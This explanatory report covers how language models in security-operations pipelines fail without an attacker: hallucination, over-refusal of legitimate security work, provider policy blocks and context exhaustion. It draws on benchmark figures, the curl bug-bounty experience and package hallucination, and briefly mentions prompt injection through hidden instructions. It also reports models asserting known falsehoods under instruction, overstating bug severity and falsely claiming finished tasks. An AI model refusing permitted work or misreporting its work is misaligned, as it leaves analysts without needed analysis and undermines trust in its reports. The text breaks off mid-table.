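# How language models in security pipelines fail without an attacker: hallucination, refusal, policy blocks and context exhaustion

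## What security pipelines ask of language models, and four ways a call can fail

A security pipeline is a chain of programs and people that turns security data, such as login records, network traffic and suspicious files, into findings, decisions and actions. Many organisations run one in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches their systems for signs of attack. Some of these teams now use large language models for a few of the steps. These models are programs trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive, which enables them to summarise a log, explain a script or judge whether an alert deserves a person's attention.

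Attackers can turn such a model against its owner, for instance by hiding instructions in a file the model reads (prompt injection). But a call to the model can also fail without an attacker. The model may state something false or refuse legitimate work, the company that hosts it may block the request, or the evidence may be too long for the model's context window.

### One call, from prompt to response

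A program uses a language model by sending a request to the provider's application programming interface (API) and waiting for the reply. The text in the request, called the prompt, usually contains standing instructions followed by the material to work on.

Models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a guide for developers, puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Common sequences of characters are single tokens, while the word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". File hashes, network addresses and encoded scripts contain few common sequences, so a page of logs probably uses more tokens than a page of prose.

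The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists limits of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens for the company's current Claude models. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, that is about 150,000 or 750,000 English words, and a busy server can log more than that in a day. The limit covers everything in the request, including earlier messages and tool descriptions, as well as the reply and any reasoning that the model writes before it.

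The reply is a structured record containing the text, a count of the tokens used and a field giving the reason the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for this field. The ordinary one, "end_turn", means that the model finished its answer. Other values mark an answer cut off at a length limit, a request to use a tool, or intervention by a safety classifier, a separate system that flags requests or outputs that appear to fall in a restricted category. Replies with any of the seven values have HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, while rate limits and server faults produce errors with codes in the 400s and 500s.

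On its own, a model can only produce text. It needs tools to search a database or open a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the calling program lists the available operations and the model writes a structured request for one of them, such as a search of last week's logins for one user. The program runs the search (for a few tools, the provider's servers do this) and sends the result back in a new request. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Engineers call the cycle the agent loop, and a model working inside one an agent. Unless someone trims the conversation, each new request contains all of it so far, so the request that leads to the fortieth search of an investigation contains the results of the first thirty-nine.

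### Where the calls sit in security work

Security operations centers (SOCs) receive more alerts than their analysts can read. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, 2025) surveys academic work on using models to help with this load. The tasks include log analysis, alert triage, vulnerability detection and repair, and incident response.

How the answer is used matters for reliability, and it varies a lot between tasks. In triage the answer is a verdict, and a verdict of "harmless" may mean that no person ever reviews the case. In log analysis it is more often a summary or a timeline, which an analyst reads or another model call takes as input. A malware analysis describes what a file does and lists tell-tale addresses and hashes, which some pipelines load straight into a blocklist. A detection rule stays in use longer than any of these. It runs against every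 new event in the monitoring system, possibly for months, and if it names a log field that doesn't exist, it will match nothing in all that time. Vulnerability reports go to developers, who have to spend time on each one whether or not the bug is real. In incident response, the output may be a command that disconnects a machine.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* with 25 incidents, 229 investigative questions about them, and 135 alerts to sort into real and false. They gave the models an agent with command-line tools to work through network captures, memory dumps, malicious documents and phishing emails. They set the difficulty at the level of a junior analyst because they reasoned that routine lower-tier work offers the most room for automation. They explicitly assume that the evidence is intact and accessible, that the models can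 reliably operate the tools, and that the environment has enough computing and data resources. These assumptions are sensible for measuring skill, but a production pipeline cannot count on any of them.

A made-up case helps to keep the numbers straight. Imagine a company whose monitoring tools raise 10,000 alerts a day. Twenty come from real attacks, and the other 9,980 are false alarms, such as an administrator running an unusual script at midnight. The pipeline makes five model calls for each alert:

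1. Summarise the alert and the log lines around it.
2. Request a search of the records for the user and machine involved.
3. Read the search results and report what they show.
4. Examine the file or script that set off the alert.
5. Choose a verdict: "close", "escalate" or "isolate host".

"Close" dismisses the alert without a person seeing it. "Escalate" puts it in a person's queue. "Isolate host" immediately cuts the machine off from the network, which stops an intruder but also interrupts anyone working on it. The pipeline makes 50,000 calls a day, and only 100 of them concern real attacks. Those 100 are the most likely to contain actual attack code, so there is little reason to expect failures to be spread evenly across all calls.

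### Faults, errors and failures

In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined three terms that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of the error.

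Suppose in the third call on an alert, the model writes that the suspicious script belongs to the company's backup software, though nothing in the search results supports this. The fault is whatever in the model makes it prone to fill such gaps. The error is the false sentence in the alert's record. If the fifth call relies on that sentence and closes the alert on a real attack, the pipeline has failed. If the alert was a false alarm anyway, the same error leads to the right verdict, and very likely nobody finds out.

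The terms depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the third call alone, the false sentence is already a failure. Avižienis and colleagues explain that when one component delivers incorrect service, its failure is an external fault for the component that depends on it. Redundancy or luck can stop the failure from spreading further, so the share of calls that go wrong does not determine the share of verdicts that go wrong.

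They also separate signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. In this report, a silent failure is an unsignalled one, which reaches the next step looking like a normal result. (Avižienis and colleagues instead use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing.) They also distinguish faults by intent. An attack is a malicious external fault. Nonmalicious faults include mistakes and deliberate decisions that turn out badly. When such decisions are made during development, they usually come from a trade-off.

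### The four failures

Hallucination is output that the model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material it was given. The invented backup software is an example. Hallucination comes from how the model learned to produce text, and it can happen even when the input is clean.

In a refusal, the model itself declines the task, usually in ordinary prose. Developers train models to turn down requests for harmful help, but much legitimate security work resembles such requests. For example, an analyst might ask how a piece of ransomware encrypts files, and so might a criminal. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal.

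A policy block occurs outside the model, when the provider's enforcement, typically a safety classifier, stops a request or reroutes it to another model. It is the smallest kind of policy-triggered failure. In the largest, the provider withdraws a model from every customer.

Context exhaustion, the most mechanical of the four failures, occurs when the material a call needs does not fit in the context window, or has to be cut or summarised to fit.

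The calling program sees something different in each case. With Anthropic's API, on its newer models, the picture is roughly this:

| Failure | What the program receives | Visible or silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | A complete answer, marked as finished | Silent |
| Refusal by the model | Normally a complete answer, marked as finished, whose text declines the task | Silent unless the program examines the text |
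| Policy block | Success code, with "refusal" as the stop reason | Visible if the program checks the stop reason |
| Context exhaustion: input too long | Error code 400, "prompt is too long" | Visible |
| Context exhaustion: window fills during the answer | Success code and a partial answer, with its own stop reason | Visible if the program checks the stop reason |
| Context exhaustion: pipeline trimmed the evidence first | A complete answer about incomplete evidence | Silent |

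Whether a failure is silent depends partly on the program that receives the model's reply. A crude script might close every alert whose analysis lacks the word "malicious". If the model replies "I can't help with examining this file", the script closes the alert. A human analyst would recognize the same reply as a refusal, and it would only be an annoyance.

The label "refusal" can be misleading. In Anthropic's documentation, it is the stop reason that safety classifiers return. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses the same label for a classifier intervening over a potential policy violation. When a model declines in its own words, its turn normally ends like any other answer, so a team that counts only the labelled cases will miss these refusals. The remedies also differ, because more context about the job may change a model's answer, while a block depends on rules that the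 customer does not control.

A policy block on legitimate security work can count as a failure even when the classifier stopped the kind of request its provider built it to stop. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the function a system is supposed to perform, which the written specification may describe badly. The security team needed an alert analyzed and still has no analysis. One can fairly object to calling this a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". In their terms, the block looks most like a deliberate, nonmalicious fault, because the provider accepted some wrongly blocked requests in order to catch dangerous ones.

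### What a longer list includes

In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025), of Microsoft Security Research, lists fifteen failure modes rather than four and groups them by where they arise. Five are reasoning failures inside the model, including hallucination, self-contradiction and endless looping. Five concern input and context, including ambiguous prompts, lost context and prompt injection. The other five are operational, such as calls to nonexistent tools, tools that break, and cost-cutting that lowers accuracy without anyone noticing. The taxonomy draws on earlier literature and does not measure how common each mode is.

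Hallucination and context loss appear in both schemes. Vinay writes that lost context produces no failure signal because the dropped text does not exist for the model. That is true when an application trims old messages, but an API that rejects an oversized prompt signals the failure clearly with an error, so the two cases call for different handling. None of the fifteen modes is a refusal or a provider's block. The nearest entry, failure to follow task constraints, concerns a model that drifts from its instructions rather than declining them. Perhaps this is because the taxonomy covers applications in general, including tools that would seldom trigger a rule about malware, such as one that summarises invoices.

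The four-part division itself has larger gaps. It omits outages, rate limits and malformed output, such as a verdict in broken JSON, a structured format that many programs use to exchange data. These failures matter and may well outnumber the others, but any service that depends on a remote system has them, and engineers already handle them with retries, queues and format checks. The division also omits plain misjudgement, where the model has all the facts right and still picks the wrong verdict. Misjudgement overlaps with hallucination, since a model that calls a malicious script harmless has in a sense stated a falsehood, but older detection software made this kind of error too.

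### The claim to be tested

The claim is that these four failures need reliability engineering separate from defence against attack, and would need it even if nobody attacked the pipeline.

It is not obvious that failures without an attacker need a separate discipline. Avižienis and colleagues put malicious and nonmalicious faults in a single scheme and address both by preventing, tolerating, removing, and forecasting them. They also complain that people keep presenting supposedly new concepts for these familiar means. The software company Red Hat argues, in a post on the security of systems built around language models, that a system should treat all model output as untrusted until it is validated. Part of its reasoning has nothing to do with attackers, since no amount of care can eliminate the chance of defects in generated code. A check that compares a reported file hash with the actual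 file will catch a wrong hash whether an intruder planted it or the model made it up. If the checks that a careful team builds against attackers already catch most of the failures that involve no attacker, a separate discipline would add little.

That argument works best for hallucination. A refused or blocked request leaves the pipeline without an analysis to validate. When the pipeline trims a log before the call, a validator can find every sentence of the answer accurate without detecting that the decisive line was cut. Policy blocks are a harder case because the classifiers behind them are themselves a defence against misuse, and a provider that tightens them may block more honest analysts along with the attackers. How far the claim holds depends on how often each failure occurs in real security work and how much of it existing defences would catch.

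## Why language models state false things, and how often

If a model attributed the suspicious script to the company's backup software when the search results named a different owner, it contradicted the material it was given, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. If the search results named no owner, the model added an unsupported claim, which is called an extrinsic hallucination. Definitions of these terms vary a little.

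*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model. The researchers asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the word was in the prompt and has only one D. They also asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling the model to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

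A program can check a script's stated owner against the search results the model read, but it needs another source to check a birthday or the reputation of a network address. An unsupported claim can also happen to be true. The script may really belong to the backup software, but an analyst who reads that in the alert's record will assume the pipeline established it. Anthropic tests for a related category, input hallucination. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), this includes inventing a file's contents and pretending to have a tool the model lacks.

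### From judging statements to generating them

Developers first pretrain a base model to imitate the distribution of text in a very large corpus, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

Their argument starts from a task that looks easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the corpus and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. A base model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, and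 "invalid" otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts then puts a floor under the share of false statements that the same model generates:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − V/E − δ

A wrong verdict either accepts a falsehood or rejects a truth. Every accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so a model that accepts a tenth of all falsehoods must generate them at least a tenth of the time. Each rejected truth has a probability of at most 1/E, so all the rejected truths together have a probability of at most V/E. Suppose they make up 10% of the corpus. If the model gives its low-probability statements about the same total probability as the corpus does, those statements make up about 10% of its output. Truths can account for at most V/E of the output within that 10%, and the rest is false. The factor of 2 appears because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the test, so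 a 10% error rate on one half adds only 5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The remaining term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model and the corpus each give to outputs above the 1/E line. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when they predict rain with 70% confidence. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the line up or down together would improve the model's training score, and training normally finds such easy improvements.

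A question about one person's birthday has 364 false responses and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If the model gets 10% of the verdicts wrong and δ is negligible, at least 19% of its birthday answers will be false.

The bound is uninformative when falsehoods don't outnumber truths. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio of truths to falsehoods (V/E) is at least 1, and Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for multiple choice. They also assume an error-free corpus, but real corpora contain mistakes that a model can copy, so actual error rates are likely to be higher. The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time.

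### Facts that appear only once

How often a language model is wrong depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data, so a model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen. But no pattern connects a person to a birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, at least about 20% of the model's birthday answers should be false.

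The link comes from an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, roughly 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people who do not appear in the corpus. A calibrated model answers such questions about as often as text from that source would, but it has no way to pick the right date.

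The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this floor, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, that correction is 12 percentage points, which lowers the 20% floor to less than 8%. With 100 million, it is 1.5 points, and the floor is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the floor, so for arbitrary facts, the share seen once in training is a fair estimate of the lowest hallucination rate such a model can reach.

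Many of the facts a security pipeline needs from a model are like birthdays, in that they can't be inferred from other information. A model can't tell from a server's name who is responsible for it, and the answer for one company's network probably never appeared in the training text.

Some false statements don't come from missing facts. One likely reason DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is that it received the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Other questions are too hard for any computer, such as what a properly encrypted message contains. "I don't know" is a valid answer to such questions, and a prompt for malware analysis should allow it.

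### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

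"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that a language model acting as judge tends to favour longer answers and often marks a fluent falsehood as correct. Models trained on such a judge's scores can learn to sound confident, because confident, fluent answers tend to score higher.

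### The confidence at which an answer pays

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to write a penalty into the question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

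Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when this expression is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9 points. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to t = 0. The expected scores for answering are:

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
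| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The threshold can also be calculated from the penalty for a mistake. If a mistake loses k times as many points as a right answer gains, the threshold is k/(1 + k). Suppose that closing a false alarm gains 1 point because it saves an analyst a few minutes, closing a real attack loses 999 points, and escalating scores 0. The threshold for closing an alert is then 99.9%. In the made-up company, 9,980 of 10,000 alerts are false alarms, so the probability that an alert is harmless is 99.8% before the model examines it, which is below the threshold. A pipeline that closed every alert would be right 99.8% of the time but lose an average of 1 point per alert.

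Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because people would otherwise argue about the right penalty, and a model tuned for one penalty would do badly under another. When the prompt states the threshold, the same model can adjust how often it abstains, which they call behavioral calibration. They suggest adding stated thresholds to established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes, because another specialized hallucination test would do little to change incentives.

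### Objections to this account

Hardly any security team deploys a base model, and the bound is informative only while the model stays calibrated. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that its confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and reject the popular view that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered only from a calculator and a database of known answers, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be a very poor model of text. The theorem therefore explains where falsehoods come from, but the grading argument is needed to explain why they persist in finished products.

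The grading argument rests on a small proof about the best strategy and a count of benchmarks, neither of which shows how strongly real models respond to the incentive to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that rewards drive guessing, and suggests that a developer can act before the leaderboards change. Kalai and colleagues worry that a more honest model would then look worse on most of the tests that customers and rivals compare.

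A model that can look facts up has less need to remember them, and Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucination. But when a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess, and empty search results are common in investigations. Search also does not help a model that miscounts or misreads text it already has.

They concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A report with one wrong timestamp and a report with an invented intruder both count as wrong. The most useful answer a triage model could give may be "Probably harmless, but the attachment would not open", which fits none of the three categories.

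### Conflicting evidence and other causes in the input

Models are often less accurate on long inputs, even those that fit in the context window. Contradictory evidence also causes errors. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, some of which the evidence did not settle. When instructed to abstain on those, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered none of them, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5-turbo still answered when it should have abstained on three of the 50 questions (6%), and it remained vulnerable to conflicting evidence. The sample is small and the models are old, but the results show the same trade-off that the threshold t controls.

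Instructions can also push a model to state false things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the company's tests of one model, sold with two levels of safeguards, and describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When standing instructions ask it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. A prompt that requires every report to name the responsible program may create a milder pressure of the same kind, since it doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer.

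Teams that fine-tune a model on their own data risk making it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first and later raised it.

### Current rates

The most useful independent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its original 6,000 questions covered business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering, with no separate category for security. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues, introduced the benchmark, which tests whether models recall facts correctly and abstain when they can't. It therefore measures extrinsic hallucination and provides little evidence of how faithfully a model reads a log.

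A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which is the rule above with t = 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many answers wrong as right scores 0. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above 0, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 44 after its release in September 2026.

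Artificial Analysis released a revised edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions agreed closely, which is some evidence that models had not simply memorised the public ones.

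Artificial Analysis reports net score, accuracy and a "hallucination rate" separately, but any two of them are enough to calculate what share of questions a model answers correctly, answers wrongly, and declines or answers only in part. Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly. Since its net score is 46, it gets 22% wrong, which leaves 10% that it declines or answers only in part. The table below applies the same arithmetic to rounded figures, so rows may not add up to 100%. It includes GPT-5.5, which led on accuracy in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. It also includes Claude Mythos Preview's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal Anthropic test of difficult factual questions without web search. Those results come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results.

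| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Declined, unsure or partly answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High), AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), original AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Developers' own reports are mostly useful for comparing models. In Anthropic's closed-book tests, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors in this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged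 one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that the error rates are much higher than in normal use.

### Why the same model can rank first and far down

Fable 5.1 leads the October ranking on accuracy alone but does badly on hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Fable 5.1 gets 22% of all questions wrong, and 32% of its responses are not correct, so its hallucination rate is 22 out of 32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%. This rate is much higher than the share of Fable 5.1's answers that are false, which is about a quarter when it gives a definite answer.

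A low hallucination rate can mislead in the other direction, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score. If the rankings cover the same models, its accuracy can't be much above 48%, and it must leave about half the questions without a full answer. In the September ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

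Which model is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 9, the value for a required confidence of t = 0.9, would give Gemini 4 Carbon a score of about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. By this arithmetic, Carbon scores higher whenever the required confidence exceeds roughly 35%. The comparison may be unfair to Fable 5.1, which might abstain more if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

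SimpleQA, a 2024 OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions, combines accuracy and abstention in an F1 score. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* defines this score as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Under this formula, an extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so a model with an F1 of 0.6 gains from a guess with a 31% chance of being right. The compilation lists GPT-4o, from 2024, at 38.2% correct and Gemini 3 Pro at 72.1%, but doesn't show how many of the remaining questions each model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

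A different OpenAI test is more relevant to the steps in which a pipeline reads supplied evidence. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, although it guesses more often than Mythos 5 on questions from memory.

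## Fabricated findings in security work, and how to check them

General tests of factual recall are a poor guide to how often models fabricate security findings. Better evidence comes from detection rules, software package names and vulnerability reports, where people have checked models' claims against something outside the model, such as a list of the machines on a network or a working copy of a program. A pipeline can automate many of these checks.

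### Detection rules with invented addresses

A network intrusion detection system raises an alert when traffic matches one of its rules. In Snort, a widely used open-source system, each rule has a header with the protocol, addresses and ports, followed by options that describe the content to look for. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested 27 open models on writing Snort rules. Each model received a description of a network and the known vulnerabilities of its devices, listed by their CVE numbers in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. In some runs it also received proof-of-concept code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. A syntax checker returned errors to the model for correction. The models produced 2,871 outputs that looked like Snort rules, of which 1,863 (65%) compiled.

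Adding proof-of-concept code raised the average share of rules that compiled from 67% to 75%, but also raised the share of hallucinated rules from 2.81% to 12.91%. A rule counted as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that was not in the supplied context, or if its description referred to a CVE or exploit that was neither supplied nor logically linked to a supplied CVE. Placeholders such as HOME_NET, which stands for the organisation's own network, did not count. Wrong addresses were more common than wrong CVEs.

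Di Filippo and colleagues offer several explanations. Exploit code often contains sample addresses, which a model may copy unchanged. It also leads the model to write a more specific rule, which has more details to get wrong. Finally, it increases the average input from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000. The experiment does not separate these causes. It also used only open models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect in current models may be smaller. The finding is still a practical problem, because a careful engineer would add exploit code to the prompt to get a better rule.

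The definition covers only errors that a program can easily detect. To look for others, the researchers filtered out the hallucinated rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model that ranked best overall, and showed a sample of the rest to people with intrusion-detection experience. Ten of the 137 people invited completed the survey, and they judged only 37.5% of the rules positively. One reviewer noticed that a rule monitored port 22, although JumpServer, the software concerned, runs on port 2222. Another rule detected file-sharing traffic, but its alert message described a brute-force attack on SSH, a remote login service. Both rules had passed the syntax checker. The 37.5% is a rough figure because there were only ten reviewers, but the four most experienced were slightly harsher than the rest, with 11 negative verdicts out of 16.

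### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers often install reusable code packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes name packages that nobody has published. A security agent could do this when it writes a script to decode a suspicious file. Usually the installation fails with an error. But if someone has registered the invented name, the command installs whatever that person uploaded. Attackers can exploit this by registering names that models tend to invent, a tactic called slopsquatting.

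Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist, using 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate of 4.80%.

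So the best open models have caught up, but commercial models have barely improved on this measure since the original study, where GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.59%. The new figures may not describe a current security agent. Two of the five models are small, and none is its developer's strongest today. They also worked without retrieval, which Churilov notes could eliminate these errors. On the other hand, the prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

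The ranking also depends on whether you count invented packages per mention or per response. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share per mention but the lowest share of responses that contain one (2.15%). It declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from tutorials that refer to a package informally. For example, the Python package scikit-image appears in code as "skimage", and a model may try to install it under that name. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that a package exists.

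Within about six months, people registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, and at least one of the 25 contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for those six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

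### Vulnerability reports and the curl project

The curl project maintains an open-source tool and library for transferring data, with an estimated 30 billion installations. From April 2019 it paid for vulnerability reports through a bug bounty on HackerOne. In *High-Quality Chaos*, lead developer Stenberg (2026) recalls that the flow of junk submissions became intense during 2025 and early 2026. Many came from people who had asked a language model to find a flaw and forwarded its answer. Such a report takes minutes to produce, but maintainers have to study it in case it is true.

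Stenberg first tried to make reporters more careful. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form asking whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did little, because they could create new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project eventually stopped paying for reports. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) gave January 31, 2026 as the bounty's last day and said the decision was an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting".

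Within months, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, although nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's April post. In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The end of the bounty removed a reason to send speculative reports, but models also improved over the same period, so curl's record alone can't show which mattered more. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, noticed the same trend, which suggests that ending the bounty wasn't the main cause.

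Maintainers had no less work after the reports improved, because more of them arrived. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg's estimate that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

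Current systems are more likely to exaggerate a bug than to invent one. On November 5, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. Each came with a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the reported behaviour. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
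| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The proposed fix in the last of these would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. But 41 of the 45 claims led the maintainers to a real defect. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but much too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently tightened its criteria for the lowest severity level, so the 11% partly reflects that change.

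### Why most escalations can be false alarms

A pipeline with a low error rate can still produce mostly wrong findings when real attacks are rare. The made-up company has 20 real attacks among its 10,000 daily alerts. If its pipeline escalates 95% of the real attacks and 1% of the 9,980 false alarms, it escalates 19 real attacks and about 100 false alarms. Only 19 of those 119 escalations, or 16%, are real. If 200 of the 10,000 alerts were real attacks, 66% of the same pipeline's escalations would be real.

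Now suppose that the company checks every escalation before an analyst sees it. The check removes 90% of the false alarms, and mistakenly removes 5% of the real attacks. About 18 real attacks and 10 false alarms remain, so 64% of the escalations are real. The result depends heavily on how many false alarms the check removes:

| Check on escalations | Real attacks left | False alarms left | Share real |
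| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 | 99.8 | 16% |
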